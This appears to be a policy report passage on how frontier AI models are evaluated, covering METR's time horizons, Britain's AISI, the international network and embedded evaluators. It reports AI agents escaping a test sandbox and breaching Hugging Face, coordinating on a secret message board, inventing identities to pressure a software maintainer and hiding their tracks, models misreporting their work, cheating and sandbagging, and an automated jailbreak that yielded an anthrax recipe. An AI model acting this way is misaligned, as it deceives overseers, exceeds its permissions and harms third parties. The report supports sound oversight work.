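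The model then attempts each task six times. METR gives it tools and a program that lets it work through many steps, and tries out the set-up beforehand on a separate, smaller group of tasks. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, which is why METR calls h the 50% time horizon. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and, for simplicity, a β of 1. The curve predicts that it will succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones.

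The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day, because METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and a colleague who already knows it would be quicker.

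| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

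The last row comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single row. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models still failed at relatively few tasks. Only five tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range that a minister told only "16 hours" would not know about.

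The human timings add more uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

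Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

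A more basic complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, inferred from other benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR accepts part of this criticism and has itself found that models do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement, on which the models were weaker. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

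Naam's objection is strong for forecasting the job market but matters less for safety, because some dangerous tasks have clear results. A hacker learns at once whether a password works, and a model that tries to copy itself to another machine can check whether the copy runs. A horizon measured on tasks with clear results is probably a better guide to these abilities than to ordinary office work. It does not measure whether a model would use them against its operators' wishes.

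### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also runs alignment tests, which measure propensity. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in them. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was due out in October and was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

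An evaluator can use a simulated job to test whether a model misreports its work or exceeds its permissions. The model gets a task, a set of tools and a limit on what it may do, and the evaluator logs every action. For example, if the model reports that it checked all the invoices but the log shows it opened only half, it has misreported its work. If it needs a file it isn't permitted to open, the evaluator can see whether it requests access, gives up or bypasses the restriction.

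Detecting a small change in a model's behaviour takes many runs. If an older model misreports its work in 1% of runs and a newer one in 2%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 runs of each to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Comparison with a predecessor also shows only whether a model has become worse, not whether the predecessor was safe. Without an agreed limit on deception, OpenAI relied on its own standard. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company shelved the model after it fell slightly short of that standard.

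The episode is good evidence that first-party testing can work, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns and the company gave up a more capable product weeks before its launch. It is weaker evidence about openness, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it. A model that is never released may also never get a system card, even though other developers and evaluators could learn from the results of a failed model. The signatories also did not settle whether the Paris promise to publish the findings of "our evaluations" covers shelved models.

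### What a reassuring result may hide

A model's capability score can differ widely from its real ability. One reason is that people may not get the best out of a model, as happened with many participants in the biology trial. Cheating is a separate problem, and Metavert says it is why METR could not give a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model steals the answer to a task, counting the run as a success overstates its ability to do the work honestly, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability because the model never had to try. The ability to steal the answer without help may also be more worrying than the ability the task was meant to test.

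To narrow the gap, METR adjusts the tools before the main test and checks afterwards whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. Developers can also allow for what the test may have missed, as OpenAI did when it took precautions against a capability it had not confirmed. This is sensible, but a company that assumes the worst about every model will restrict some harmless ones, and its competitors may not do the same.

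A model that recognises a test can also distort capability scores by doing badly on purpose, which makes it look safer than it is. METR checked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it had another AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. The reading also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions that helped METR judge whether the results were misleading.

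This approach depends on access to the model's full reasoning, and even an evaluator with that access must assume that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. METR expected the approach to need considerable further work as models improved.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now monitors the full record of what such models do inside the company, including their reasoning, and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them. The monitoring partly avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, because it covers their ordinary work. But it detects misbehaviour only after it has begun, and outsiders cannot examine the records unless the company gives them access.

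Results also go out of date quickly. At the present rate, time horizons roughly triple in six months, the time between the end of the biology trial and its publication. Time horizons measure software skill, not laboratory help, but they give an idea of the pace. Even specialists misjudge it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this much too low, and said so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure for public models was 27 hours, close to her first prediction, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

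METR responds by continuing to test models and build longer tasks. Each time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important model. Its online list, last updated in May 2026, had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A shared repository would have the same problem on a larger scale. Unless each entry gives the exact model version and test date, readers could take an old result as reassurance about a new model.

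### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) had broken out of one of its cyber tests and into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained that OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards that stop its public models from attempting certain cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment with almost no internet access, but they found a previously unknown weakness, escaped, and searched for material that would help them solve the test.

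Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also obtained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In a separate test on the same day, another internal model used what earlier agents had left behind to give itself new access.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what had happened. According to their account, as summarised in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents had cooperated through a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

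Whether this counts as loss of control depends partly on why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were trying to complete the cyber tests, which would mean they were hacking as instructed but broke into the wrong systems. That is a fair point, since an unfiltered model told to hack is a poor guide to how a customer's assistant behaves. But the agents crossed a boundary that their operators had set, and nobody stopped them in time. Cotra, one of the three researchers, also told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to pass the test.

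Reuters reported on 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and hacking other systems, and that European regulators planned formal investigations of both companies.

The most informative of these tests are also the most dangerous to host. Once the safeguards are off, only the test environment keeps the model from reaching other people's computers. Hosts should assume that the environment has an undiscovered flaw. They can keep real passwords and keys out of the model's reach, delete everything left over from earlier runs, and have someone watching who can shut the test down. AEI, an American think tank, asked why the escape had taken so long to detect, reasoning that engineers watching in real time should have been able to stop it.

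OpenAI made similar changes. It says it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also tightened its alignment training and thresholds, and held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August. The alignment changes are important because the outside researchers thought that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

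Few outside evaluators have OpenAI's security staff or its money, and OpenAI still failed to contain its agents. If the Paris Call leads to more independent testing, more organisations, including universities and small charities, will run unfiltered models. They may do better to run the riskiest tests on a developer's or a government's secure systems, though this would make them somewhat less independent. They also need to consider bystanders such as Hugging Face, which was neither the developer nor the evaluator but became a target because the agents inferred that it might hold something useful. Whoever hosts a test could at least avoid tests whose answers are stored on someone else's servers, and agree beforehand whom to call if a model escapes.

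## Government institutes and their international network

Governments are obvious candidates to do the independent testing that the Paris signatories want, because several of the states that signed already have institutes to do this and the declaration names the institutes' network. Britain's institute has by far the longest public record of testing frontier models before release, but it reportedly lost access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, about two months before both companies signed.

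### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AISI reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. AISI's funding is nearly nine times that amount at the article's exchange rate.

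Some leaders of the UK AI Security Institute come from the industry it tests. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining. Selling shares removes one conflict of interest, but testers may also hope to work for the companies whose models they test. Hiring nobody from the industry would avoid this problem but would probably make the institute's tests worse.

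AISI has no regulatory power, so it gets unreleased models only when developers agree to provide them. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that customers never see, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers also worked with early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Its agreements therefore include at least one major developer, Google, that did not sign the Paris Call.

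Accounts differ on how much AISI learns about how companies build their models. The institute says it has privileged access to their "development approaches", while The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts could both be true if companies explain their safety methods but keep the training secret. In either case, AISI has less access than the companies' own staff.

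An institute may also get too little time. AISI found a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI's evidence for the fix came from outside testing that it had organised itself. A developer that gives an evaluator early access and then changes the safeguards can truthfully say that the model had an independent test, even though the test covered an earlier version of the safeguards.

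### What AISI finds and what it publishes

The Star describes an AISI red-teaming session in which a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the system. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies.

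AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on The Last Ones is about 26% to 88%.

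AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a "step up" over the model's predecessors. AISI has since published results for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3. But it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It published its first overview of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after two years of evaluating models. When AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether it found nothing, found something alarming or never had access to the model.

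### A government test that reached real people

In the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AISI had an incident of its own, even though it was testing on a government's secure systems. To compare two cyber ranges, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see their full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations.

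The worst case involved an agent that tried to get harmful code accepted by an open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

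AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have taken unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for Sol. These rates are rough. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

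AISI ended the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody was watching the evaluation live, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and planned an independent review by METR. Few developers have published such a frank account of their own mistakes, and AISI's would be a good model for entries in the Paris repository.

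AISI later tested for similar behaviour in simulations, where no real maintainer could be targeted. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### The weeks without new models

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

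Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Ticong notes that AISI had reported Mythos 5's misconduct only weeks before but could not check the improvement before release. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either.

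The July incident might explain Anthropic's decision, since the company paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, but it explains OpenAI's less well. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, attributes the interruption to a White House hold. On 12 October she reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had given an assurance that AISI would keep its pre-release access.

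The US government had already shown in June that it would restrict who could use a model. It blocked Mythos over safety fears, then two weeks later let Anthropic supply it to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Paris signatories made no provision for such restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to support independent evaluators, but the US government, which has the most power over both companies, made no commitment. If it forbids them to share a model with Britain, they can blame the government and say they have kept their promise.

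### France's INESIA

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in January 2025. It brings together four public bodies without being a separate legal entity: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises jointly coordinate them.

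This arrangement was quick to set up and gave INESIA experienced staff from the start. LNE brought expertise in certifying measurements, and ANSSI in how attackers work. But four bodies with other duties are slower to redirect than one institute with its own budget, and a developer releasing a model in ten days needs to know which body to contact.

Inria has the clearest new funding. In September 2026 it launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA*, 2026). The money comes under France 2030, the state's investment plan. The whole programme costs roughly a fifth of what AISI spends in a year. It funds research that may produce better tests, but it does not fund a team to run them on new models as they are released.

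ANSSI was still working on its method in August, when it invited bids for an outside review of how it planned to conduct future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Asking for criticism before the tests start is good practice, but the request suggests that ANSSI was not yet ready to evaluate a frontier model at short notice.

INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, four weeks after the Paris meeting. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents this as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI safety, since France is far behind the United States and China in building models. In July, INESIA had already written advice for the International Network on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power and access are short. It recommended asking which decision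 a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

Under the Paris framework too, a small institute should fund an evaluation only if the result could change somebody's decision.

### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", and the British government stressed public trust and AI adoption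 in its announcement.

Only Britain, Canada, France and Japan, of the network's ten members, signed the Paris Call. The signatories saw a role for the network in making evaluations "accessible to countries across different regions", but most of its members have no obligation to help.

The members first practised testing together in November 2024, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They compared their methods and tried two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account of the pilot. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

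The members published their third and largest exercise, on agents, in July 2025. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. Two unnamed models did the tasks and two others graded them, while people checked the grading. In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases. Even in its best language, the better model did so in only about 57%. In an earlier exercise that tested ordinary conversations, pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap suggests that a model that gives safe answers in conversation may behave much less safely once it has tools.

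In the human checks, the two grading models gave different verdicts from people in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the graders were too lenient because they missed inconsistencies. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report different safety rates only because they used different graders.

Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two unnamed open-source models on two public sets of hacking tasks. All three teams began with the same settings, allowing ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and then each changed some of them. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although the institutes warned that stronger models might benefit. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limits on computing changes the measured ability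 of newer agents, so a shared setting soon goes out of date. The two models ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores.

The members ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods. They anonymised the models in the third exercise, so a minister could learn from it how to design a test but not which company's product was safer.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). The guide deals sensibly with the problem of developers choosing their own test conditions. Evaluators should always grade answers by the same rules, but they may adapt the instructions they give each model if they want to measure its best performance. They should then record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

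The guide covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, propensity tests and uplift studies, so it doesn't cover the biology trial with 153 beginners, METR's time horizons or the alignment tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Much of the advice still applies to agents, which the members intend to cover next. For now, the network's common method is least developed for the dangers that the Paris signatories singled out.

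### The American institute outside the Call

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) represents the United States in the network. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The network based its guide largely on a NIST document, so American methods will probably influence a Paris framework that the United States has not endorsed.

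CAISI and AISI agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They evaluated OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In July 2026 they jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking. However, the United States is not listed among the participants in the network's third exercise, and its cooperation seems to vary by project.

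CAISI has no promise to keep about the shared repository, even when it tests the same model as AISI.

### Which signatories could test a frontier model

| Signatory | National body | Seat in the network | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI | Yes, as coordinator | Tests frontier models before release |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes | Helped lead the joint exercise on languages |
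| France | INESIA | Yes | Added tasks to the agent exercise and varied its settings |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes | Analysed records of the hacking tests |
| Finland, Netherlands | No comparable institute | Through the EU | The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests |
| Norway | CAISS, a research centre | No | Analyses developers' system cards |
| Bahrain, Sierra Leone | No comparable institute | No | None |

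In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Japan, France and Canada have the skills to test models they can obtain, especially open-weight ones, but they would need permission from the developers, and perhaps from the US government, to test the newest closed models.

Finland and the Netherlands can rely on the European Commission, whose AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, according to Levy's *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (2026).

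Norway's Centre for AI Security and Safety, at the research institute Simula, takes a cheaper approach. It compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to test the models. A small country can make such a comparison without anyone's permission. The comparison can reveal that a developer has stopped reporting an awkward result, but not whether the reported results are true.

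Bahrain and Sierra Leone would depend almost entirely on what others publish. If AISI shares its full findings only with British agencies and close allies, signing will give Sierra Leone's government little information beyond what the press reports. The repository could therefore matter most to signatories that can contribute little to it.

### Whether states should do the testing

The best argument for state evaluators is that they can use secret knowledge about weapons. AISI had already made this argument by October 2024, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ. State evaluators also have a public mandate. Parliament can question the minister responsible for AISI, whereas a private evaluator answers to its board and funders.

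Critics can point to September 2026 as proof that voluntary access fails when it is most needed. Defenders could reply that AISI apparently regained access within weeks, and that developers have a reason to cooperate, since AISI finds flaws they would prefer to fix before criminals find them. But that gives a company no reason to hand over a model when it expects a damaging result, so a legal right of access would be better than a voluntary arrangement.

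National interest is harder to deal with, because a law in one country cannot remove it. France wants Mistral AI to succeed, and INESIA may have to test the company's models. When British and American testers report that a Chinese model trails American ones, some readers in Beijing will doubt the finding even if it is correct. If Kenya, Singapore and the EU repeated a British test and got the same result, favouritism would be an unlikely explanation. But the network's tests have so far been for practice, and a rival country cannot repeat a test on a closed model that its institute is not allowed to access.

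State testers are useful because they know how to build weapons, which is also part of the reason they cannot publish everything they find. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. This is a better starting point than the single word "non-sensitive", but it still leaves each institute to decide what to withhold. A government that has just attracted a developer's new offices may judge more findings to be sensitive.

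State institutes are best placed to test whether AI models can be misused for weapons or cyberattacks. Without access similar to that of a developer's own staff, they are less able to judge the risk of losing control of a model.

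## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few private evaluators work in their offices, with access to unreleased models and some internal records. These evaluators see things that Britain's AISI usually does not. The agreements with them also affect what the Paris Call requires, because the developers promised to support outside evaluation only where this was "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

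Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, before it signed. OpenAI announced its own on 16 November, a week after signing, so on a strict reading its existing practice when it signed was older and looser. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other subjects.

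### Why evaluators want to work inside

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model it runs. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

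Apollo's example is the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the two models involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so an evaluator who tested products shortly before release would never have seen it.

METR had already tried a halfway arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed, but METR reported that they had held back nothing important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions noted in the text. In this pilot, Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, gave METR more access than the declaration requires of the companies that signed it.

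In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The United States had therefore obtained a similar promise from developers, although it did not join the Paris Call.

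### METR's access at Anthropic

Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave them company computers and a place to work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help criminals and some, such as how much computing power it uses in training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are therefore to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company can, however, require narrow redactions.

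METR takes no payment from Anthropic. It does accept free tokens, meaning free use of the company's models.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Each would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is to red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic calls this embedded evaluation, in which evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. In September, it said that many details were still unsettled.

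### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, four days before the Paris meeting. It had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is hard for an outsider to measure with only a customer account. The speedup is directly relevant to loss of control, because a company whose models do most of the work of improving their successors may find it harder to understand and correct those successors.

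METR's work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

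METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

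When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this judgement was very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, rather than twice the old rate.

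Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is hard to reconcile with its promise of narrow redactions. The two sides may have agreed to those terms in the summer, before the October announcement. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

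In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR received a private version of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed by then. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing this finding.

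METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed in response to the criticism.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

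On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

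The reason has some merit. If the redacted evidence shows how to use AI to speed up AI research, publishing it would help competitors go faster, which is what worries people about the finding. But this concern applies much less to letting a parliamentary committee read the evidence in confidence.

Financial auditors also publish an opinion and keep their working papers private, but in the United States a regulator can inspect those papers and punish auditors for poor work. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has a comparable right to inspect METR's evidence, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

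The refusal is also an early indication of how a developer may interpret "non-sensitive" in the Paris Call. Anthropic and Britain had both signed the declaration less than four weeks earlier. Anthropic withheld the evidence because it was commercially valuable and useful to other developers, and the declaration gave the committee no grounds for appeal.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the company's and the evaluators' announcements.

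Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will check whether training rewards models for undermining oversight, whether tests can provoke a model into doing so, whether a model has done so during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI is to provide unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and access to researchers. Apollo will publish two reports.

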